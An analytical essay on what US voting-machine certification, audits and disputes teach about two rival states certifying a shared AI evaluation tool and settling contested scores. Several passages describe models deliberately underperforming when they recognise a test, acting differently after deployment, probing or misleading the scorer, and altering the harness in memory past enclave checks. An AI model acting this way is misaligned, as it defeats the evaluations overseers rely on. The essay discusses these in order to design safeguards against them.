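B can do even better by sampling only the 700 recorded failures. At least 100 of them would have to be wrong to hide a dangerous model, so a sample of 20 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the errors. A would worry instead that the tool had recorded failures as successes, so it would want to sample the 300 recorded successes.

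The work increases quickly as the score approaches the limit:

| Recorded successes | Wrong verdicts needed to reach 400 | Runs to rescore for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 29 |
| 350 | 50 | 57 |
| 380 | 20 | 138 |
| 399 | 1 | 950 |

One wrong verdict in the sample would not prove that A's model was over the limit. If an honest scorer makes mistakes in 2% of runs, a sample of 29 has a 44% chance of including at least one mistake. B should respond as election auditors do, by rescoring more runs and, if necessary, all 1,000, which is a practical number. At half an hour per run, B's experts would need about 15 hours for the sample and 500 hours for the full set.

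### What rescoring cannot reveal

These calculations assume that the transcripts are authentic. Transcripts have a weakness that hand-marked ballots don't, because the harness writes them, whereas voters mark their own ballots. If A controls the harness, A could replace a good answer with a bad one before calculating the hash. B would then correctly score the bad answer as a failure, just as auditors would correctly count a ballot that a machine had printed with the wrong name.

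Forging a failure is also easier than forging a success, because A only has to damage a working solution rather than obtain one. A wants failures, so B would need a separate record of the model's answers, made as the model produced them, on equipment that A could not alter alone.

B must also be able to recognise a correct answer. Rerunning the tool's own tests isn't enough, because they may reject correct solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified did. B's experts would have to judge the work itself. If they recognised only 70% of wrong verdicts, B would need to rescore about 42 runs instead of 29. A second scoring program could save time, but the result would still depend on software. Rivest and Wack rejected a similar idea for voting for that reason, in which two machines from different manufacturers would check each other.

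Rescoring also can't show whether the test pushed the model hard enough. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 could both have come from accurate transcripts. A transcript shows what the model did under the test's conditions, so B would need to run the model under better conditions to find out what else it could do.

B also can't easily tell whether a model held back. A model that can do a task may fail it deliberately, because its developer trained it to or because it has recognised the situation as a test. Its transcript could look much like that of a model that tried and failed. Election auditors don't face this problem, because a vote counts whether or not it reflects what the voter really wanted. Rivest notes that the correct outcome isn't defined until voters have made their choices. A model's score, by contrast, is supposed to measure an ability that existed before the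 test.

Halderman compared voting software that behaves well only during tests with Volkswagen's emissions software, which did the same. Auditors can catch such voting software because they examine ballots from the real election. The 1,000 runs are a test, so B can't use them to catch a model that behaves differently once A deploys it. B would need records of what the model does after deployment.

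## Getting the losing side to accept the result

A good audit can give officials strong evidence that the right candidate won, but the losing candidate's supporters may still not believe it. In the 2020 general election, Americans cast almost 95% of their ballots on paper that officials could audit, up from less than 80% in 2016, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Survey of Voter Beliefs about Election Integrity in 2020 and 2022* (2021). Many of Donald Trump's voters still distrusted the result.

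They might have distrusted it because the evidence was weaker than officials claimed, or because people tend to judge an election by who won it. There are signs of both in Georgia.

### Three counts in Georgia

Georgia counted its 2020 presidential votes by machine, then by hand, then by machine again. *Trump Campaign Disputes Georgia Hand Count Audit* (Ozimek, 2020) reports that the hand count gave Joe Biden 2,475,141 votes and Donald Trump 2,462,857, a lead of 12,284. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican Secretary of State, said the hand count had proved that the machines were accurate, but Trump's campaign disputed the hand count.

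In January 2021, some weeks after the hand count, pollsters asked Georgia voters whether the state had counted November's votes as people intended. Ninety-nine percent of Democrats and only 31% of Republicans were confident that it had, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Confidence in the 2020-2021 Elections in Georgia* (2021). Just over half of Republicans were "not confident at all". The survey had 500 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points. The margin for each party would be wider, but still far too small to explain the 68-point gap.

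Republicans had more faith in the handling of their own ballots, so much of their distrust was apparently about other people's votes. In January, 71% of them were confident that their own votes would count as they intended, down from 93% in October.

The hand count might have reassured some people, and Republican confidence might have been even lower without it. The survey can't rule this out, because there was no otherwise identical state without a hand count to compare with Georgia.

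After Trump won Georgia in 2024, about 92% of Georgia voters were confident that their ballots had counted as they intended, up from 78% after the 2020 election, according to Niesse (2024), in *UGA poll shows Democrats lost trust in elections with 2024 losses*. Republicans' confidence rose and Democrats' fell. The machines had not improved between the two elections, because Georgia had put off installing Dominion's repairs, so many voters were probably reacting to who won.

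### Officials claimed too much for the hand count

Philip Stark, who invented the risk-limiting audit, thinks Georgia's count proved much less than Raffensperger said. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, Stark (2024) compared the tally sheets that counting teams filled in by hand in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, with the spreadsheet officials used to add up the results. There were 1,927 sheets but only 1,916 rows, so at least 11 sheets were never entered.

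Those 11 sheets had 2,288 votes for Biden and 1,582 for Trump, so including them would have increased Biden's lead by 706. But together they held over 3,900 votes, about a third of the statewide margin, and nobody had done the simple check of counting the sheets. Stark also found ballots that Fulton County's machines had counted at least twice. Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, called the audit report "sloppy" and "inconsistent" in a November 2021 letter.

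Most Georgians voted on touchscreens that print the ballot, and even a perfect hand count can't detect a printing error that the voter missed. In the Center for Election Innovation & Research's November survey, 90% of respondents said they had checked their printed ballots. But the studies Stark cites found that few voters do, so people probably overstate how carefully they checked when a pollster asks.

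Stark argued that the election was so poorly run that nobody could prove who had won. He found no evidence of widespread fraud and did not claim that Trump had won. He accuses Raffensperger of treating his argument as a claim that the election was stolen, and of dismissing the experts who made the argument as conspiracy theorists. If Stark describes this fairly, Raffensperger made a mistake. An official who announces proof and turns out to have lost 11 tally sheets has given suspicious people a real error to point to.

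These errors can't explain most of the Republican distrust in January 2021, though. Voters had heard by then that some counties had found uncounted ballots during the audit, but Kemp's letter and Stark's analysis came later.

### What experiments show about audits and trust

Surveys taken after real elections can't easily separate the effect of an audit from everything else voters have heard. In a 2023 working draft, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues tried to isolate that effect using invented elections and a sample of 2,000 Americans.

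They told one group only that the Democrat had won a presidential election. A second group also learned that an audit had confirmed the winner. Two more groups were told all this and the size of the discrepancy the audit had found, either 0.02% or 1% of the vote.

Hearing about the audit made no detectable difference to people's confidence in the election. People who were also given a discrepancy figure were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but no more confident that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. The effect was about the same for both figures. This is odd, because a 1% discrepancy is large. In Georgia in 2020 it would have been about 49,000 votes, four times Biden's lead. Perhaps any precise number makes an audit sound more thorough.

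The researchers then asked people to choose between pairs of counties whose audits differed in several ways. Publishing the results increased confidence the most, and keeping them secret reduced it the most. People also preferred audits that covered 10% of the ballots to those that covered 1%. The number of miscounted ballots the auditors had found (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect.

Republicans and independents preferred to have an outside contractor do the audit, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues connect this difference to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican legislators hired outsiders to review the 2020 results and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. One party may therefore see an auditor as an opponent even if the other considers that auditor independent.

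*Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports the first findings of another experiment, which are more encouraging. Researchers randomly assigned people to see a graphic about either a real audit or recycling. The audit graphic made people more confident in elections in the place the auditors had checked, but not elsewhere. That limits its value in a national contest, where a losing party can accept the results from most counties and reject those from one large city.

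Both experiments asked respondents about elections they had no stake in, without a defeated candidate telling them every day that someone had cheated. Case, Atkeson and colleagues write in *Election Transparency* that researchers still know "relatively little" about whether information about audits changes anyone's mind. Audits may help a little, especially when officials publish them, but nobody has shown that they can close a gap like Georgia's.

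### Who could read the code

Most voters will never read a voting machine's source code, but they might believe an expert from their own side who has read it. For years, manufacturers claimed the code was a trade secret and showed it to few people outside the testing laboratories.

California's 2007 review was an exception, and the state took precautions to protect the manufacturers. Blaze and colleagues read Sequoia's code in a room at Berkeley with a monitored alarm and special locks that the building's master key did not open. They kept the code on external drives, which they put in a safe whenever the room was empty. Their computers were on a network with no connection to the internet or the university. Nobody outside the project, including the cleaners, could enter the room.

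When the team delivered its report, it destroyed all the proprietary material it had received. The public version described the flaws but left out file names, function names and line numbers, which the team put in a confidential annex.

These rules let the public learn about serious flaws without giving everyone the code. They also made the findings harder to check, because a reader without the annex could not look up the faulty line, and anyone reopening a question later would have needed a new copy of the code. The state had chosen the reviewers through the University of California, so a political party that distrusted either one had no reviewer of its own.

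The main argument against wider access is that it helps attackers, which is a serious concern in elections because software repairs are slow. Manufacturers also worry that competitors will copy their work. And since any large program has flaws, a losing candidate could present a flaw that nobody exploited as proof that the election was stolen.

But secrecy has protected the code badly. Diebold's code had leaked by 2003, and in early 2021, as Stark notes, people associated with Trump got improper access to the voting system in Coffee County, Georgia, and copied and distributed its software and data. Some of Trump's allies then had Georgia's code, while the public did not. Blaze and colleagues thought a sophisticated attacker without the source code could probably match or exceed their own attacks. If so, secrecy hinders honest reviewers more than determined attackers.

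Access for only one side can be worse than no access, because a party that examines a machine alone can hide a flaw until after the election and reveal it only if it loses. Early in Trump's second term, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to buy a voting machine secretly, hack it and give the findings to the White House, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Officials Asked Election Security Agency to Secretly Obtain and Hack*, which summarises a ProPublica investigation. The appointees told CISA's staff not to warn the manufacturer of any flaws. One former official feared that the administration would save the findings to use against a result it didn't like. The staff said they couldn't carry out the request, and the appointees eventually gave up. The account relies on unnamed former officials, and the department did not respond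 to questions.

VotingWorks avoids much of this problem because anyone can read its code. Its VxSuite 4.0 was the first open-source system to get federal approval, according to *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026). VotingWorks could offer its system in very few states before the EAC certified it in September 2026, so there is little evidence on whether losing candidates find its results easier to accept.

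### How an expired certificate became an argument about the 2020 election

Pro V&V, one of the two laboratories that test voting systems for the EAC, received its accreditation on 24 February 2015. Under the EAC's manual at the time, accreditation lasted no more than two years and expired on the date printed on the certificate. The EAC did not issue Pro V&V a new certificate until 1 February 2021.

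People who rejected the 2020 result noticed the gap and argued that Pro V&V had not been accredited when it tested machines used in the election, and that the machines' approval was therefore invalid.

The EAC blamed an "administrative error" that occurred between 2017 and 2019, in a statement that Parker County, Texas, put on its website. The agency said it had audited Pro V&V in 2018, postponed the 2020 audit because of the pandemic and completed it in early 2021. It argued that under HAVA, only a vote of the commissioners can revoke a laboratory's accreditation, and they had never held one.

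The critics had a better case than this reply suggests. Revoking an accreditation is different from letting it expire, and the manual used the word "expires". The manual did let a laboratory in good standing keep its accreditation while the EAC considered its renewal or had too few commissioners to vote. But the EAC was short of commissioners only from March 2018 to February 2019, which covers a year of the almost four-year gap. The EAC did not say in its statement whether Pro V&V had applied for renewal on time.

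Even so, the lapse was weak evidence against the election result. The EAC was still supervising the same laboratory, and the date on the laboratory's certificate could not affect how votes were counted. Someone who doubted the machines' accuracy could learn far more by checking the paper ballots.

The EAC then changed the rule in July 2021. In *EAC Notice of Clarification 21-01* (2021), it explained that the date had only ever been a reminder to reassess the laboratory. It replaced the section on expiry and stopped printing an expiry date on certificates. This brought the manual into line with the law, but a suspicious reader could easily conclude that the EAC had removed the rule it had been caught breaking. The EAC could not easily dismiss such lapses as trivial, because it had earlier faulted CIBER for not following its own written procedures.

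A calendar reminder in early 2017 could have prevented the dispute, but the EAC was still publishing answers to objections in October 2023. By then the objections were about which official had signed the certificates.

### Who controls the certifier

Congress designed the EAC so that neither party could run it alone. The president nominates its four commissioners and the Senate confirms them, and no more than two may belong to the same party, according to Connecticut Public's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). A quorum is three, so two commissioners from one party can't meet and vote by themselves.

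The drawback of this arrangement is that the EAC stops making policy when seats are empty. All four seats were vacant from December 2011 to January 2015, while Senate Republicans tried to abolish the agency, according to Stella.

On 25 March 2025 Trump tried to direct the EAC's work himself. In Executive Order 14248, he ordered it to amend VVSG 2.0 so that voting systems would not record votes in barcodes or QR codes, except to help voters with disabilities, and would give voters a paper record they could check (quoted in States United Democracy Center's 2025 comments on the draft guidelines). He also gave the EAC 180 days to review systems under the new standard, recertify them "if appropriate" and rescind all certificates based on earlier standards, according to the Congressional Research Service.

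The rule on barcodes has a good technical argument behind it, because voters can't read them. Georgia's touchscreens print the voter's choices both as text and as a QR code, and Stark points out that the 2020 audit never checked whether the two matched. The timetable was much harder to defend. The 180 days ended on 21 September 2025, when only one system had a certificate under VVSG 2.0, and amending those guidelines would have made even that certificate out of date. Almost every county would have been using equipment without a current federal certificate.

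The courts ruled against much of the order, but mainly over other provisions. In April 2025 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., temporarily stopped the EAC from requiring proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form. In October the same court ruled that the president has no authority to order such a change, because the Constitution makes the states and Congress responsible for election rules (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025)). In January 2026 a judge ruled for Washington and Oregon that the president could not add his own conditions to federal election funding (Washington Examiner's *Judge rules Trump funding threat over voting forms is unconstitutional*).

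The section on voting machines received less attention. Nineteen states sued in Massachusetts without challenging it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. Lawyers for some of the plaintiffs in Washington, D.C., confirmed in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) that they had not challenged it either. The October ruling's reasoning seems to apply to this section too, since a president who can't rewrite a registration form on his own presumably can't rewrite a voting-machine standard. But a court would have to decide that, and the outcome is uncertain because the EAC is a federal agency running a programme that Congress made voluntary.

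On 9 July 2026, four months before the midterm elections, Trump then dismissed the two Democrats among the commissioners who would have had to carry out the order, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland. Christy McCormick, a Republican, resigned, and the other Republican had left earlier in the year. The White House said the president could remove officials who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections, and cited the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (2026).

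Voters should arguably be able to hold somebody responsible for a federal agency, but the case for making that person the president is weaker for the EAC than for most agencies, because the president leads one of the parties competing in the elections. Congress had limited each party to two seats for that reason.

The commission has kept working. Its staff can certify systems and distribute grants without commissioners but cannot make new policy or change the guidelines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hovland told Stella that the commissioners had prepared procedures for this situation. On 9 October 2026 the EAC still had no commissioners, so nobody could adopt the guidelines that Trump had asked for or hold the vote needed to revoke a laboratory's accreditation. If Pro V&V or SLI began doing work as poor as CIBER's, the EAC would have no lawful way to remove it permanently.

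Withdrawing a system's certificate also involves a set procedure, as Hovland and a co-author pointed out in September in an article for the Center for American Progress, *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* (2026). Hovland has an obvious interest in the matter, but the procedure is a real protection as long as the people who run it can't be dismissed for following it.

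### What a rival could ask for in advance

American candidates don't negotiate the terms on which they will accept defeat, but two rival states could. The conditions below are inferred from these cases, and nobody has tested them in an agreement about AI.

B should choose some of the experts who read the code and watch the tests. Searching for one neutral expert would probably fail, since Republicans and Democrats couldn't agree even on what kind of auditor to trust. Taking part may also persuade people more than reading a report does. After several Republican-led counties in Georgia counted ballots by hand in 2023, conservative activists said the counts had helped restore trust, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That is only their impression, and the machines had passed the check. B's leaders would also be easier to reach than millions of voters, because a few officials can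 question their own experts directly.

Both sides should receive every finding at the same time. Otherwise B's experts could keep a flaw secret until a result went against them, as the former official feared the White House might do.

The two states would agree on the tasks, the scoring rules and the 40% limit before an evaluation, and neither could change them alone. Any later change would apply only to later evaluations. A new government in either country might have good reasons to want a stricter standard, as Trump had for objecting to barcodes, but it should not be able to use that standard to cancel results it has already received.

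The agreement should include a procedure for disputes that lists the kinds of defect that might turn up and the remedy for each. An expired certificate would call for a new certificate and perhaps a quick inspection of the laboratory. Missing records would require a recount of the records, and a flaw that could have changed scores would require a new test. Without such a list, the losing side can use any defect as a reason to throw out the result, while the winning side can dismiss them all.

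Objections should also have a deadline. Pro V&V's certificate had been out of date for more than three years when Americans voted in 2020, and anyone could have objected before the election. If B could have discovered a problem before the test, B should have to raise it before the test. Problems that nobody could have known about would stay open to challenge for a fixed period, and the reviewers should keep the code and records for at least that long instead of destroying them when they deliver their report.

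Before the result is known, each state would sign a statement of the evidence that would make it accept an unwelcome score. B might promise to accept 300 successes if its experts rescored an agreed sample and found no more errors than the agreement allowed. A would make the same promise about a score of 410. Signing early works best when neither side knows who will lose, but A will know its own model well and may be able to guess the score. The states should therefore make the promise once, for every model tested over several years, before A has built most of them.

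A government can break a promise to accept a test result as easily as a candidate can refuse to concede. But it would have to explain why it was rejecting a test that its own experts had approved, under rules it had signed. Elections offer no direct evidence of how much that embarrassment would deter a government with a strong military or commercial reason to reject the result.

One person had the power to dismiss EAC commissioners from both parties, so the balance between the parties depended on that person not using it. A joint body run by A and B would avoid that weakness if each state could remove only its own members. But either state could then stop the body's work by recalling its members, much as empty seats have repeatedly stopped the EAC from making policy. The states could adopt the precaution Hovland described and let the technical staff continue testing under the existing rules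 until the seats were filled. They should also let the staff suspend a failing laboratory, which Congress did not do.

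## Certifying an AI evaluation tool between rival states

Before A and B could promise to accept a score, they would need a tool that both had approved. Nobody has yet certified such a tool for two rival states. Researchers have proposed many ways to check whether a country is keeping an agreement about AI, but most of their work is about chips and models. They have written much less about how a state could come to trust the scoring program.

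### What the proposals say about the software

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for an evaluation that another country could believe. The evaluators must have the right model, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to. They thought researchers had nearly solved the first two in theory, at least for simple evaluations. The evaluation would run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. They doubted that existing chips could keep out a determined government, and estimated that a usable version was one to four years away.

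Inside the enclave, the two countries would run "mutually verified evaluation code". Scher and Thiergart don't explain how the countries would verify it. They suggest that the countries could instead design an AI system together to do the evaluation, but then both would have to trust that system.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. The paper takes the set of evaluations as given, because a country could have perfect tests and still have no confidential way to run them.

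Baker and colleagues do cover the security of the inspector's own software. For each layer, from chip to application, they list ways to disclose the design, confirm that the disclosed design is the real one, test it for flaws and repair them. American election officials arrived at much the same steps. Baker and colleagues also have a partial answer to the problem of large supporting programs that nobody has time to read. Linux has millions of lines of code, but some of the programs that keep virtual machines apart on a shared computer have only tens of thousands. One security expert they interviewed thought such a program would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

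Software that passed all these checks could still produce a meaningless score. Baker and colleagues argue that a system of checks is only about as reliable as its weakest part, because a cheater will target that part. If A can lower its score by exploiting the scorer, better chips won't help B.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A shared evaluation tool falls under the two harder kinds of work, although they think general frameworks such as Inspect would probably not expose national secrets. They also warn that a state helping to build a checking tool could hide a "verification backdoor" in it that would let the state fake compliance later. To counter this, they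 propose developing the tool in the open and paying outsiders large rewards for finding flaws.

The most practical advice on joint design comes from work on hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival countries could trust a security device attached to AI chips. The countries could vet an existing design, but a suspicious state might fear a weakness too subtle for vetting to find. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The countries could instead design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could build its own version, and the device would lock if the two versions gave different outputs.

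A and B could adapt this last idea by each writing a scorer from the same rules. People would read the transcript wherever the two scorers disagreed. Both scorers would repeat any mistake in the rules, so people would also need to check some of the runs on which the scorers agreed.

### The first trials, in 2026

In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported a trial that comes closer to what A and B would need. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had seen before. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

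The system used a secure enclave, a chip with secret numbers burned into it by its manufacturer. The chip uses a key derived from those numbers to sign a hash of the software it is running. Each side checks this signed statement, called an attestation, before uploading anything. Each side then reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs the code only when both have approved it. A side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

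That last rule protects secrets, but a hidden scorer limited to adding and comparing numbers could still count wrongly. A and B would therefore have to forbid hidden code in the scorer.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. The model needed some proprietary Google code that outsiders could not inspect, and the evaluators accepted this. Outsiders could not reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system because the builds include private signing keys. Google owned the model and the computers, and its own service signed and checked the attestation. Half of the 30 people who wrote the paper work at Google.

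These gaps would matter more between rivals than they do between a company and evaluators who trust it. The method assumes that the owner of the computers and the chip manufacturer won't conspire, but Baker and colleagues assume that a government might coordinate the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user against the inspector.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did. Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to find those steps easier.

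Other research from 2026 mostly doesn't cover the evaluation software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, but doesn't address whether the declared work obeys the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen after someone detects a violation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a domestic problem, but draws a distinction that A and B would need. Attestation can show that an agency ran the approved program, but it takes separate audits and human reviewers to judge whether the program evaluates applicants well.

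In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could manage this sort of work on protocols, but it is far less than a shared tool with a binding limit.

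The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose two lead researchers work in Beijing and Cambridge, calls for countries to coordinate evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. It leaves out military uses of AI, where rivals would probably find agreement hardest.

### How far the comparison with voting holds

| Question | American voting systems | A tool for A and B | Does the precedent hold? |
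|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the software? | A private manufacturer that wants to sell it | One state, both states or a third party | Partly. Both need outside testers, but a state wants a particular score and not just a sale |
| Who profits from a flaw? | Usually nobody knows in advance | A profits from scores that are too low, B from scores that are too high | No |
| What must stay secret? | How each person voted | The tasks, A's model and the records of its attempts | Partly. Officials can show the public an unnamed ballot, but A and B can't publish a task they want to use again |
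| How often does it change? | Counties keep equipment for about ten years | New models arrive within months | Yes for approving exact versions, no for the timetable |
| What survives for a recount? | Paper that voters marked or could check | Transcripts and files that the harness recorded | Partly. B needs a record that A could not alter |
| Who settles disputes? | Courts, which officials must obey | Nobody whom both states must obey | No |
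| Can the thing measured interfere? | A vote can't, although a voter might tamper with the machine | A capable model might | No |

The history of voting-system certification is most useful for the technical work of certifying an AI evaluation tool. A vague requirement, an untested function or an unapproved file causes similar problems whether the software counts votes or an AI system's successes on a test.

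Arms control is a closer precedent for some of the rest. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. As Bucknall and colleagues describe it, the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, at the agreed resolution. It may also supply the aircraft. Rival states have therefore already agreed on how to inspect an instrument that one would use to measure the other. But a camera's resolution is much easier to check than a scorer's judgement, and a scorer, unlike a camera, may be manipulated by the AI it evaluates.

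### No court above both states

When an American candidate disputes a count, a court can order officials to produce the ballots. A and B could agree to send their disputes to arbitrators, but nobody could force the losing government to obey. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly refers apparent violations to governments, which then decide what to do.

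The agreement would therefore have to state what happens if the two states can't agree. A short, fixed pause followed by a decision from a third laboratory limits what either side can gain by stalling, as it does with disputed faults in the tool.

Baker and colleagues suggest that when evidence is ambiguous, the inspecting side should first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious activity more closely, then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case it could demand that the other side switch off some of its computers. Partial penalties would discourage a state from committing many small violations, each too doubtful to punish on its own. Baker and colleagues also cite arms control studies that favour a permanent commission of experts from both sides, who can sort out misunderstandings quickly.

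Such a commission could not enforce its decisions, so its influence would depend on each state's ability to respond in kind. If the tool tested B's models as well as A's, A would know that B could copy any trick A used to escape a bad score. This would restrain both states while they both valued the agreement, but it would do little once either thought it could win the competition outright.

### When a state profits by hiding a flaw

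California hired its reviewers in 2007 to report flaws, and they had nothing to gain from hiding one. But State A's engineers might find a flaw that lowers A's scores and not report it. If the tool tested both states' models, the best flaw to hide would be one that only the finder knew how to trigger. State B might also find a flaw that let it copy A's model during an evaluation, which B's intelligence service would probably not want to report.

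Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw is worth 100 points to A as long as B doesn't know about it. If testers expose the flaw, A loses that benefit, and there is a 25% chance that B can prove A knew, in which case A would lose 200 points. If only A's own laboratory examines the tool, and it has a 20% chance of exposing the flaw, hiding the flaw is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 200, or 70 points. If B's laboratory examines the tool instead and has an 80% chance, the value falls to 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.25 × 200, or −20. With these numbers, A does better to report the flaw once the chance of exposure is above two-thirds.

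Rescoring old evaluations after each repair would also reduce the 100 points, because the benefit of a false score would be temporary. A state that promptly reported a flaw should face no penalty for having benefited from it, because a penalty would give its engineers a reason to hide the flaws they found.

Rewards for outside researchers would help, because most outsiders don't care which state gets the better score. But an outsider who found a valuable flaw could sell it to A or B, and either might pay more than the official reward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges another risk of openness, that published work on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some details and keeping others confidential. For this tool, the states could publish the code and keep the tasks secret.

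### When the model acts on the tool

In August 2026 METR reported that AI agents under test had tried to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Voting officials have to worry about people who tamper with machines, but AI evaluators also have to worry about what the system they are testing might do.

Such a model could spoil an evaluation without any help from A, and the result might not help A. If its training had rewarded high scores, the model might raise its score above the limit. It could also lower its score, which would make it look safer to deploy.

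Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would catch this kind of interference. If a model changed its harness, the hash would no longer match the approved one and the evaluation would stop. But they say the enclave hashes each layer of software when it loads, so a change made in memory afterwards might go undetected. A model whose answer misled the scorer would not have to change the software.

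The safer design keeps the scorer on a separate computer that the model can't reach, and gives the scorer only copies of the model's finished work. A third machine, which neither state could alter alone, would record everything that passed between the two computers.

Keeping the certification up to date also becomes harder. The simple program that stands in for A's secret model in the laboratory can attack the tool only in ways its programmers thought of. A stronger model might find others. The certificate should therefore name the most capable model that testers used to attack the tool, and the states should repeat that part of the review when a much stronger one becomes available.

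### One complete certification

This example follows A and B from the start, with nothing yet written, to a disputed score. All its numbers, including the time limits, are illustrative.

| Stage | What the states choose | When the stage ends | Time limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | The tool to start from and the rules for scoring | Both states sign the rules, and two laboratories get the same results when they try the tests on a practice tool | 12 weeks | One extension of four weeks, then the talks have failed |
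| 2. Laboratories | One laboratory each and a third from another country | A lottery picks the third from the names that neither state has struck out | 4 weeks | The lottery uses the names that remain |
| 3. Build | The source code and the computers that compile it | Both laboratories produce the same hash | 2 weeks | The developers correct the build and start again |
| 4. Laboratory tests | 600 prepared attempts | The laboratories have run them all. The scorer passes with five or fewer wrong verdicts | 8 weeks | The tool fails |
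| 5. Hostile review | Which faults the developers must correct | No known fault could change more than 10 verdicts in 1,000 | 16 weeks | The third laboratory decides whether the remaining faults are serious |
| 6. Approval | To approve the tool or name a requirement it has not met | Both sign, or the third laboratory rules on the objection | 2 weeks | The approval takes effect |
| 7. Evaluation | The model and the harnesses to test | The tool has completed 1,000 runs with each harness | 3 weeks | Unfinished runs count as successes |
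| 8. Dispute | Which runs people should read | The runs still in dispute can't change the decision | 30 days | The third laboratory's verdicts stand |

States A and B start from an existing open-source framework, because both can already read it, and remove everything they don't need. Each state writes a scorer. They argue hardest in the first stage, over how to treat cheating, and the talks can fail. The requirements must also state who checks each item and what they measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies the same test to national rules, and doesn't count a duty to hold regular audits if nobody has specified what an audit examines.

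In the fourth stage, both states know 200 of the prepared attempts beforehand, and A and B each secretly write another 200. A recent programming contest shows why the secrecy is useful. Contestants wrote fast programs for a standard matrix calculation, and each entry had to pass a fixed set of checks. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an audit of five entries that had all passed. Four contained code that recognised how the organisers had constructed their test cases. A scorer could likewise be programmed to give honest verdicts on attempts its programmers had seen and dishonest ones on the rest.

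With 600 attempts and a limit of five errors, a scorer with a 2% error rate would have about a 2% chance of passing, while one with a 0.5% error rate would have about a 92% chance. The laboratories should also check whether the errors raise or lower the score. If both were equally likely, five errors would all lower the score only once in 32 tries. These figures hold only if the prepared attempts resemble what real models produce.

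The time limits for the first six stages add up to 44 weeks, or 48 if the states use the extension. A failed build would add more time. For later versions, the states will already have requirements and laboratories and can run the laboratory tests during the hostile review, so the work should fit into the last six months of the old certificate.

### The disputed score

State A now submits a new model. The model scores far below the limit of 400 successes on one harness, so the states disagree only about the other. On that harness, State A's scorer records 370 successes and State B's records 402.

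The two scorers agree on 362 successes and 590 failures, and disagree on 48 runs. Experts from each state read those 48 transcripts without knowing which scorer gave which verdict. By the end of the first week, they have agreed on 41 (27 successes and 14 failures), which brings the total to 389 agreed successes. Even if the other seven were all successes, the total would be 396, so the experts set them aside.

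B then points out that both scorers might have made the same mistake. Four more successes among the 590 failures they agreed on could be enough to reach the limit. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the four, a sample would have to include more than half of the 590, so the experts read them all. At half an hour each, this takes four people from each side about two weeks. They find six successes that both scorers had missed.

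The certain total is now 395, and the seven runs matter after all because they could raise it to as much as 402. The third laboratory reads them in the last week and counts three successes. The final score is 398, so A may deploy its model.

B's government will probably be furious, and it has a reasonable complaint about the rule it signed. If a model's true success rate is exactly 40%, its score will fall below 400 by chance nearly half the time. A could also resubmit the same model after it fails, and with three tries the model would pass at least once about 87% of the time.

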